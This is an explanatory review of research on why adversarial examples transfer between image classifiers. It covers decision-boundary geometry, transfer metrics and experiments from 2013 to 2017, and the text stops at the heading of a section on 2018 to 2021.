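# Decision-boundary geometry and the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers

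## Classifiers, decision boundaries and transfer

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. An example made to fool one classifier often fools others too, including classifiers with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this adversarial transferability, or transfer. It matters in practice because an attacker who cannot look inside a system can train a substitute, find adversarial examples for the substitute and try them on the original system. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) report success rates of around 30 to 70% for this method in earlier studies.

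Much of the work on why adversarial examples transfer is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label, and an adversarial example is made by moving an input a short distance across the boundary between two regions. Whether the same move also crosses a boundary of a second classifier depends on where that classifier's boundaries lie, and Katzir and Elovici claimed that it depends only on that.

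### Scores, labels and boundaries

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point x in a space with one dimension per number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three numbers per pixel, so its space has d = 150,528 dimensions. The classifier f computes a score for each class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on, and labels x with the highest-scoring class. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x), which separates the points where class i scores higher from those where class j does.

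At some inputs where classes i and j tie, a third class outscores both, so the tie does not affect the label. The decision boundary consists only of the inputs where the classifier's top two classes tie, so crossing it changes the label.

To define an adversarial example, Katzir and Elovici take a correctly classified input x and add a perturbation δ. The result, x′ = x + δ, is adversarial when

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

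The bars stand for the size of the perturbation and ε for the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size as straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm) or as the largest change to any single number in the list (the ℓ∞ norm). An ε of 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets each pixel value move by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The definition treats any change of label as a mistake, regardless of what the altered picture shows, on the assumption that a change this small cannot turn a cat into a dog.

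### Two classifiers

In a transfer experiment, the researcher makes the adversarial example on one classifier, the surrogate f_S, usually with full access to its parameters. Then the researcher tries it on another, the target f_T. Katzir and Elovici write the outcome as two indicator functions, which equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- non-targeted transfer: T_N = 1 when f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x) and f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x);
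- targeted transfer: T_T = 1 when f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x) and f_T(x′) = f_S(x′).

Suppose both classifiers label a photograph "cat", and after the perturbation the surrogate labels it "dog". If the target labels it "fox", the example has transferred in the non-targeted sense only. If the target also labels it "dog", both functions equal 1. The word "targeted" has a second use. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class beforehand, and *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that share few adversarial examples, counts a targeted success only when both models output that class. Katzir and Elovici's function requires only that the two models make the same mistake, whether or not the attacker chose it.

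### Distance, gradient and curvature

In two dimensions, we can picture the input as a dot on a sheet of paper and the decision boundary as a line. The boundary distance is the length of the shortest step from the dot to the line. Fawzi and colleagues define it for any number of dimensions as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

The distance to the line in a given direction is never shorter than the boundary distance, which is measured along the shortest route. If the line is straight and the direction makes an angle θ with the shortest route, the distance in that direction is the boundary distance divided by cos θ. At 60 degrees it is twice the boundary distance, and at 90 degrees the direction is parallel to the line and never meets it.

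In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Reaching the boundary in a random direction therefore takes a step about √d times as long as the shortest one, a factor of nearly 400 for the 224-pixel image. Fawzi and colleagues proved this for flat boundaries, extended it to slightly curved ones, and found that real deep networks follow it closely. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with two-dimensional slices through an image in random directions, most of which show the boundary far away.

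This makes transfer surprising. If the two classifiers' boundaries were unrelated, a perturbation made on the surrogate would affect the target little more than random noise, and few adversarial examples would transfer. Transfer rates of 30% or more mean that the classifiers share some weak directions.

Attackers find such directions mostly through the loss gradient. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on input x with true label y, and its gradient with respect to x points in the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. If the loss is drawn as contour lines on the sheet of paper, the gradient is an arrow pointing uphill, at right angles to the contours. With two classes and the standard loss, the decision boundary is one of these contours, so an arrow that starts there points directly across it. Farther away, the arrow may point in a different direction.

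Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients at the same input, so it is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Smoothness describes how slowly a single model's gradient changes as the input moves. In *TRS*, a model is β-smooth if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ and any label, its gradients differ by at most β‖x₁ − x₂‖. A small β means that gradients at neighbouring points are nearly equal, and at β = 0 the gradient is the same everywhere.

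Boundary curvature is how sharply the boundary bends. In two dimensions, it is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely at a given point, so a straight line has curvature 0 and a circle of radius 2 has curvature one half. For more dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues use a ball instead of a circle. Inside each of the two regions, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary at the given point. The curvature there is 1 divided by the radius of the smaller ball. Curvature differs from smoothness, although papers sometimes use "curvature" for both. A classifier can have a flat boundary and still have a loss gradient that changes a good deal from one input to the next.

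### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

An attack should make the classifier as wrong as possible while keeping the perturbation small, but these two aims conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off in its comparison of more than 100 attack implementations. Most methods fix one aim and optimize the other.

A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it stops just past the surrogate's boundary. A fixed-budget attack searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that causes the worst error, which may take it far beyond the boundary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence" attacks.

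For transfer the difference is large. Put the surrogate's boundary on the sheet of paper as a vertical line 1 cm to the right of the dot, and the target's as another vertical line at 1.5 cm. A minimum-distance attack on the surrogate moves the dot a hair more than 1 cm and fails on the target. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 2 cm moves it the full 2 cm and crosses both lines. The two classifiers have not changed, and the transfer rate has gone from zero to one. In this flat picture the minimum-distance example transfers only if the target's boundary is at least as close as the surrogate's in the direction of the attack. The fixed-budget example needs the target's boundary only to lie within ε. (With strongly curved boundaries a long step can also leave the wrong region again, so going farther does not always help.)

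Another reason the minimum-distance test is harsh is that the attack follows a direction chosen because the surrogate's boundary is unusually close there. Unless the two models share something, there is no reason to expect the target's boundary to be equally close. Katzir and Elovici used an attack of this kind, and the adversarial examples it produced lie very close to the surrogate's boundary. Most work on improving transfer uses fixed budgets instead.

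The usual scores for the two kinds of attack are not comparable either. Researchers rate fixed-budget attacks by the share of inputs they fool at a given ε, and minimum-distance attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) says that testing at only one ε carries its own risk, and takes up an older warning that a weak attack can make a model look robust.

### Counting transfers

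Suppose an experimenter perturbs 100 images that the surrogate labels correctly. Eighty of the perturbed images fool the surrogate, and 40 of those also fool the target. The transfer rate is 50% if it is calculated over the 80 images that fool the surrogate, or 40% if it is calculated over all 100. Both conventions are in use.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, divide by the 80. They define the rate as the probability that the perturbed version fools the target, given that it fools the surrogate and that both models label the original correctly. *TRS* uses the joint probability of all these events, which here means dividing by the 100. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that the joint rate also depends on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack. In the example, if a stronger attack fooled the surrogate on all 100 images and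 the target on 50 of them, the joint rate would rise from 40% to 50% while the conditional rate stayed at 50%.

The count can also include the 20 images on which the attack failed. Suppose the target mislabels 10 of them both before and after perturbation, and 2 others fool the target but not the surrogate. Two more conventions then give two more numbers.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Count | Rate |
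|---|---|---|---|
| Target fooled as well as surrogate | images that both models had right and that now fool the surrogate | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Both models right before, both wrong after | all images | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Target's label differs from the true one | all images | 52 of 100 | 52% |
| Target's label differs from the true one | images the target had right before | 42 of 90 | 47% |

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count every target error over all images. An earlier overview, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), calls the target's share of errors the "fooling rate". Wang and colleagues run every attack on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255 and, unless they state otherwise, use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

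Their results show that the choice of denominator matters. The simplest attack in their comparison fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of the images and another network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. So at least 54 of the 1,000 images count as transfers to VGG-16 although they do not fool the surrogate, and a conditional rate would exclude them. Another target was adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on perturbed images to make it resist them. Four attacks with success rates of 36.5% to 66.5% on VGG-16 all have rates between 39.7% and 40.8% on this target. Because these rates vary so little, the successes they count are probably largely images that the model misclassifies with or without a perturbation.

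*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) avoids this by counting only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, as in the last row of the table. This separates errors caused by the attack from errors the target already made. The paper also treats every pair of models as two cases, A to B and B to A, so 60 detectors give 3,540 ordered pairs.

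How one combines results across surrogate-target pairs matters at least as much as how one counts successes within each pair. When Mamede and colleagues averaged over all surrogates, their two attacks had mean success rates of 7.21% and 19.52%. When they counted an image as a success if any eligible surrogate and either attack produced a version that fooled the target, the mean was 64.48%, even though they had excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. Katzir and Elovici instead report the share of 100 target models that each adversarial example fools, so their denominator is a number of models, not images.

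A low transfer rate may also mean only that the target is hard to fool with any attack. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues for a measure that does not depend on the target's own robustness, and tracks success as a function of perturbation size instead of at a single ε. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds a normalised transfer rate for comparing targets that differ in their robustness to direct attacks.

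Wang and colleagues advise researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because real attackers would have to. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can move a point that lies just past a decision boundary back across it.

### What fixes a boundary

Katzir and Elovici name three things that determine the decision boundary a classifier learns: the training data, the learning algorithm and, for neural networks, chance.

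The data are points with known labels, and the boundary has to run between points with different labels. Where there are few points, the data constrain the boundary little. The algorithm determines the general form the boundary can take. A linear classifier separates two classes with a single flat surface, a decision tree cuts the space into boxes, and a deep network can produce very complex surfaces.

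Training a network is partly random. It starts from random initial weights and improves them step by step, and in regions with little data the initial weights may affect the final boundary. Many training programs also shuffle the data at random. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so an experimenter can train a second network with a different boundary by changing only the seed and keeping the data and algorithm the same.

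## 2013 to 2017: transfer is discovered and explained by similar boundaries

Researchers discovered in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. Over the next four years they found the same effect in other kinds of classifier and on larger images, and came to explain it by the fact that models that learn the same task have decision boundaries that lie close together. Most of the measurements come from small models that recognise handwritten digits, and even the largest experiments used image classifiers that newer designs have since replaced. Researchers have since measured the boundaries of other networks, most recently in 2026.

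### The first transfer experiments

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained six classifiers on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns a new representation of images by reconstructing them.

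For each classifier, Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-distance attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give an image a chosen wrong label. The exact minimum is too hard to find for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. They then tested the perturbed training images on the other classifiers.

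The table gives the error rates of four of the six classifiers when used as targets, as percentages of all perturbed images. "Size" is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

| Examples made on | Size | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
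| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| Network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Network, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| No perturbation | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

Adversarial examples made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network on 20.3% of the images, while larger random noise fooled it on none. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, though size also matters. Among the linear classifiers, the one with the strongest weight decay took the largest perturbations to fool, and these transferred best to the neural networks. The one with the weakest decay took perturbations less than half as large, and hardly any of them transferred.

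The table omits two targets, the linear classifiers with more weight decay, which made many mistakes even without adversarial perturbations. The worse one mislabelled 21.2% of the unperturbed training images. It mislabelled 21.1 to 24.8% of the adversarial examples made for four of the five other classifiers, so very few of those errors can be due to transfer.

All six classifiers might have shared weaknesses only because they had learned from the same images. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained network A (two layers of 100 units) and network B (layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and network C (the same design as A) on the second. This time they perturbed test images, on which each network had an error rate of about 2%. They also stretched each perturbation to a size of 0.1 without changing its direction.

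| Surrogate and target | Training images | Error, smallest perturbation (size about 0.06) | Error, stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B to C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C to B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | – | 2.2 to 2.6% | 2.6 to 2.8% |

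With the smallest perturbations, networks trained on different halves of the training images had barely higher error rates on each other's adversarial examples than on noise. Stretching the same perturbations raised the error to between 22 and 50%, so in many cases the other network's boundary lay in the same direction, only a little farther out. Networks trained on the same half had error rates of 96 and 98% on each other's stretched examples. Sharing training images therefore helps transfer but isn't necessary for it. Each setting had only one network, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary between training runs.

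Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples do not simply result from overfitting to one model or one sample of data. They described the examples as improbable "pockets" that lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They did not explain why two networks would share the same pockets.

### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. It argued against the idea that these examples lie in small pockets of input space. If they occurred only at such precise locations, there would be no reason to expect two highly irregular models to share them, let alone give them the same wrong label.

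A linear classifier computes a score w·x, where w is its list of weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest possible increase comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

ε · m · n.

For example, if every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the score rises by 19.6 over 784 pixels. Pixel changes of the same size but with random signs would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.7. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows, so images with many pixels are easy to attack.

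The same reasoning gave Goodfellow and colleagues a fast attack for neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the loss as if it were linear near x and takes a single step,

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J),

where ∇ₓ J is the loss gradient with respect to the input. This is a fixed-budget attack. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear classifier had an error rate of 99.9% on the results, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, had 89.4%.

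On this account, a perturbation works if it is long enough and points even partly along the gradient, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image along the attack direction and found that the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of step lengths. Two models with similar weights would have overlapping regions of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks do have similar weights, because each resembles the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that classifier learns almost the same weights from another sample of the data.

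To test this, they made adversarial examples on the maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to certain stored points. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks agreed on 54.3% of their shared errors. Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would give about 11% agreement.

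The greater agreement with the linear classifier fits the hypothesis. However, the RBF network is a poor example of a non-linear model, because it also predicted the linear classifier's label 53.6% of the time. Some digits also look alike, so two models might both mistake a 4 for a 9 without having similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues said only that linear behaviour explains a significant part of the shared mistakes.

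"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% on examples made against a single member. Changing the seed therefore did little to prevent transfer in this experiment, but the perturbations were large. They changed each pixel by up to 0.25, about four times the root-mean-square size of the smallest perturbations in the 2013 experiment with split data.

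### Transfer between learning algorithms

If transfer came from a weakness peculiar to neural networks, other kinds of classifier should escape it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared neural networks with four other techniques:

- logistic regression, which learns a linear classifier;
- support vector machines, here also linear, which keep the boundary as far as possible from the training points;
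- decision trees;
- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images.

The first experiment measured transfer between models trained with the same technique. For each technique, it used five models trained on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. The 10,000 test images were then perturbed strongly enough to fool the model they were crafted on almost every time. More than 94% of these adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. The other three techniques were more resistant. The linear explanation predicts the result for logistic regression, because training such a model has a single best solution and similar data lead to nearly the same flat boundary.

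To test transfer between techniques, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images. The support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% of the adversarial examples made using the logistic regression model, and the decision tree mislabelled 87.42%. The same examples can therefore cross both the box-shaped boundaries of a decision tree and the flat boundary of logistic regression, if both boundaries are close enough in the direction of the attack.

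The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made on. The decision tree was the easiest, with rates between 47.20% and 89.29%. These rates count all mistakes on the perturbed images, including those the target would have made on the original images. The attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes, about 1% of the possible total compared with 11.5% for the neural network, logistic regression and the support vector machine. For that reason alone, examples made on the tree were less likely to transfer.

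Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google ran as online services. They trained a logistic regression surrogate on the services' answers to 800 queries. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%.

### Large image classifiers

MNIST has ten classes and small grey images, so it was unclear whether these findings would hold for photographs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks labelled correctly.

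The transfer rate is the percentage of perturbed images that the target misclassified, calculated here from its reported accuracy. With perturbations of root-mean-square size about 23 on a 0 to 255 scale, the surrogates misclassified every example made from them, and the targets misclassified between 61 and 95%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on 14 to 33% of the images. Transfer was not more likely when the surrogate and target had similar designs. ResNet-50 misclassified 83 images perturbed using VGG-16, compared with 82 and 79 for the two other ResNets.

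When Liu and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, of size 1.2 to 1.6, all of them still fooled the surrogate but only 0 to 16% transferred. The MNIST experiments had also shown that an example just past the surrogate's boundary usually stays on the correct side of the target's.

Transfer with a chosen label was much rarer. Liu and colleagues picked a wrong label for each photograph, far in meaning from the right one, and made perturbations that caused the surrogate to assign that label. No target network assigned the chosen label to more than 4 of the 100 images, and larger perturbations did not help. When they attacked four networks at once and tested on the fifth, it assigned the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images.

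Yet when the attacker chose no label, the models often made the same mistake. Among the examples made on VGG-16 that fooled both models of a pair, the two gave the same wrong label, out of 999 possible, in 12.8 to 40% of cases. The models favored a few wrong labels (each gave 7 to 15% of the images the label "jigsaw puzzle"), but models that erred independently with these preferences would agree only about 1 or 2% of the time. Under Katzir and Elovici's functions, these matching errors are targeted transfers, even though the attacks were untargeted.

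Liu and colleagues then measured the cosine between different models' loss gradients at the same image. The average for every pair of models was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow's view that adversarial perturbations line up with weights that different models share, at least on ImageNet.

The cosines are small but well above chance, since the cosines for random directions average nearly zero. If the target's boundary were flat, then at a cosine of 0.02 it would be 50 times as far away in the surrogate's direction as by the shortest route, compared with nearly 400 times in a random direction. The large perturbations were about 14 to 19 times as long as the small ones that fooled the surrogate, so a slight alignment may have been enough for many of them to transfer.

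To examine the boundaries directly, Liu and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional slice of input space through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. They marked the region that each of the five networks labeled correctly, and the edges of these regions lay close together. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even though the gradient came from only one of the networks. The first wrong label along that gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther from the photograph, the models' labels differed.

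VGG-16's correct region also had a small hole near the photograph, inside which the network gave the wrong label. The other networks had no such hole, so a small perturbation that ended inside it would fool only VGG-16. No slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a single step along the gradient can seldom reach a label chosen in advance.

These pictures are suggestive, but they show one photograph in one plane, and the match is judged by eye. Liu and colleagues said that the aligned boundaries only partly explain transfer.

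### Counting shared adversarial directions

A year later, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made the first measurements of how close the boundaries are, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They began by asking how many independent directions lead to adversarial examples. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

Their method looks for adversarial directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Suppose that the loss must rise by γ before the label changes, and that the attacker may take a step of length ε. If g is the gradient and the loss rises linearly, the step works when the cosine between its direction and g is at least

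α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest possible number of perpendicular directions with this property is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where d is the number of dimensions and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if each square is at least α², there cannot be more than 1/α² of them. To reach this limit, one arranges the directions evenly around the gradient, as the three edges at a corner of a cube are arranged around the cube's long diagonal.

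If a flat boundary is at a distance of 1 and the attacker can take a step of length 5, then α is 1/5, and 25 mutually perpendicular steps can all reach the boundary, each at an angle of about 78 degrees to the shortest route. A step of length 10 raises the number to 100, so the number of directions depends strongly on how far the attacker may go.

The required rise γ is unknown, so the researchers tried several values and kept the one that produced the most actual misclassifications. They allowed steps of length 5 and counted a transfer only if both models had labelled the original image correctly. The table gives averages per image.

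| Models | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks, MNIST | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional networks, MNIST | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figure of about 25 dimensions in the paper's abstract comes from the simpler, fully connected networks. For the pair of convolutional networks, only slightly more than two directions transferred on average. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and were the standard design for images at the time.

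The directions that fooled the surrogate can also be mixed. In the fully connected case, a random mixture of length 5 fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. So even when few of the individual directions transferred, most mixtures of them did. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, comments that the directions are not enough to form a basis for the whole adversarial space but are a good indication of its size, and that even small adversarial spaces can overlap between models.

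Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. This method can find smaller perturbations, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 94% for the main method on the same pair of networks. For 70% of the images, none of the directions it found fooled the target network.

The researchers repeated the count on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps to be classified as harmless or malicious. They described each app by 1,000 yes-or-no features and looked for separate groups of at most ten features to flip. On average, 42 groups fooled the surrogate, and 22 of these also fooled the target. Flipping ten features at random did not increase the error rate.

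### The distance between two boundaries

If so many directions transfer, the two boundaries should lie close together, and Tramèr and colleagues measured whether they do. It is impractical to map a whole boundary in 784 dimensions, so they measured along straight lines from each test image x. They used three directions:

- the legitimate direction, towards the nearest test image of another class;
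- the adversarial direction, towards an adversarial example made on the surrogate;
- the random direction, towards a random input that the surrogate puts in another class.

For a direction d of length 1, let m_S be the smallest distance t at which the surrogate's label for x + t·d changes, and let m_T be the same for the target. They called the difference the inter-boundary distance:

b = |m_S − m_T|.

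They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 and averaged the results over the test images, for every pair drawn from a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network. The boundary was nearest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones. For most pairs and directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to the surrogate's boundary. For instance, with logistic regression as the surrogate, its boundary was about 4 from the image in the legitimate direction, and the other two models' boundaries were less than 1 from the surrogate's. For two neural networks in the adversarial direction, the average distance from the image to the boundary was 1.64, and the average distance between the two boundaries was 0.32.

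By definition, the target's boundary is never farther away than m_S + b. For an image with exactly these average values, the surrogate's boundary is at 1.64 and the target's is at either 1.32 or 1.96. A minimum-distance attack stops just past 1.64, so it transfers only if the target's boundary is at 1.32. A fixed-budget attack of length 2 crosses both boundaries in either case, and Tramèr and colleagues allowed a length of 5. More generally, if b is smaller than m_S, a step twice as long as the one that just fools the surrogate always reaches the target's boundary.

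In 784 dimensions, the distance to a flat boundary along a random direction is typically about 28 times the shortest distance. If the surrogate's adversarial direction were unrelated to the target's boundary, the distance to that boundary along the surrogate's direction would be about 46 instead of 1.96.

Tramèr and colleagues' numbers also agree with those from 2013. The earlier root-mean-square change of 0.06 over 784 pixels corresponds to a straight-line length of about 1.7, close to their 1.64. The stretched perturbations had a length of 2.8, long enough to cross a boundary at 1.96. Nearly all the stretched perturbations transferred between networks trained on the same half of the data, but at most half transferred between networks trained on different halves, so separate training data probably push the boundaries farther apart.

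Measuring the distance between boundaries in the adversarial direction is nearly the same as measuring transfer, since an example transfers when its perturbation also crosses the target's boundary. The boundaries were also close in the other two directions, which is better evidence for the boundary explanation because no attack on the surrogate produced those directions.

The averages hide differences between images. An average inter-boundary distance of 0.32 could include a few images where the boundaries are far apart. The distances in adversarial directions were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which the researchers attributed to the way their program handled more than two classes. The method also records only the first crossing, so it misses cases where a larger perturbation makes the target's label correct again. Liu and colleagues had seen ResNet-152's label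 change from wrong back to correct more than once as they moved one photograph further along VGG-16's gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same measurement to test whether adversarial training moves the decision boundary. With an ordinary network as the surrogate and an adversarially trained one as the target, the average inter-boundary distance rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The sum of 1.64 and 0.63 is still far below 5, so most perturbations should have been long enough to transfer. They concluded that adversarial training leaves the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly makes the gradients less useful to an attacker.

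This small average shift is hard to reconcile with the 2014 experiment, in which an adversarially trained network had an error rate of only 19.6% on examples made on an ordinary network, although the perturbations could be as long as 7. The designs differed, and the 2014 network had trained on the same kind of perturbation it was tested on. Even so, a small average shift along one kind of direction does not show how far adversarial training moves the boundary in other directions.

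### When transfer must happen, and when it fails

By 2017, transfer had been observed so often that it could seem like a general law. Tramèr and colleagues stated the hypothesis that if two models have low error on the same task and both are vulnerable to adversarial examples, then examples made on one will transfer to the other. If this were true, an accurate model could resist transferred attacks only if it also resisted direct ones.

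They first showed that a form of it holds in some cases. Their perturbation uses no surrogate at all. It takes the difference between the average images of two classes and moves each input a fixed distance towards the other class. For a linear classifier that separates the classes well, this direction is usually harmful. To extend the argument to other models, they wrote each classifier as

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b,

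where the sign of f gives the label, b is now a constant, and φ turns the image into a list of features. In a neural network, φ is everything except the last layer.

Let δ be half the difference between the two classes' average features. When the image moves, its features move by α times δ plus β times a vector of the same length perpendicular to δ. (This α is a new quantity, unrelated to the cosine above.) Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and δ, and y the true label, +1 or −1. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate, the perturbation fools the model on at least some inputs whenever

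average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |β|.

When −yα = 1, an average image moves to the midpoint between the classes. The last term accounts for sideways movement that might cancel the effect. Its coefficient is 1 at Δ = 0.5 and approaches 0 as Δ approaches 1. The condition therefore requires a shift between the average images to remain mostly a shift between the average features.

The researchers tested this on MNIST's 3s and 7s with a shift of length 4, which left the digits easy for a person to read.

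| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Δ | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

Every linear or quadratic model they found with a Δ of zero or less had low accuracy. They concluded that any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model for this task must share adversarial examples. The convolutional network did not meet the condition and lost the least accuracy, but it still mislabelled 24% of the shifted images. On DREBIN, changing fewer than ten features per app in the same way reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

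Tramèr and colleagues then built a case where transfer fails, again using 3s and 7s, with a linear and a quadratic model. On the ordinary images, both models were more than 98% accurate, and perturbations of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

They then changed two pixels at the centre of every image and allowed pixel values to be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel alone is enough to identify the digit, because each can be positive or negative in both classes, but their product is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A linear model cannot use this product because it only adds up weighted pixels. A quadratic model multiplies pairs of pixels, so it can classify every image from these two alone.

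After training on the new images, both models were still easy to fool, but by different perturbations. An ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model, while changing the signs at the centre to flip the product fooled only the quadratic model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

This refutes the supposed law, because both models were accurate and vulnerable and had learned from the same images, yet their adversarial examples did not transfer. The learning algorithm determined which pattern each model used, and so where its boundary lay. Shared training data are therefore not enough to make two boundaries similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2019 theory that attributes transfer to non-robust features in the data. The two central pixels are an extreme example of such a feature.

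The counterexample is artificial because the researchers added a feature to the data that perfectly predicts the class but that only one of the models could use. They left open whether any real data set contains such a feature.

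## 2018 to 2021: asymmetry, gradients and smoothness challenge the boundary explanation

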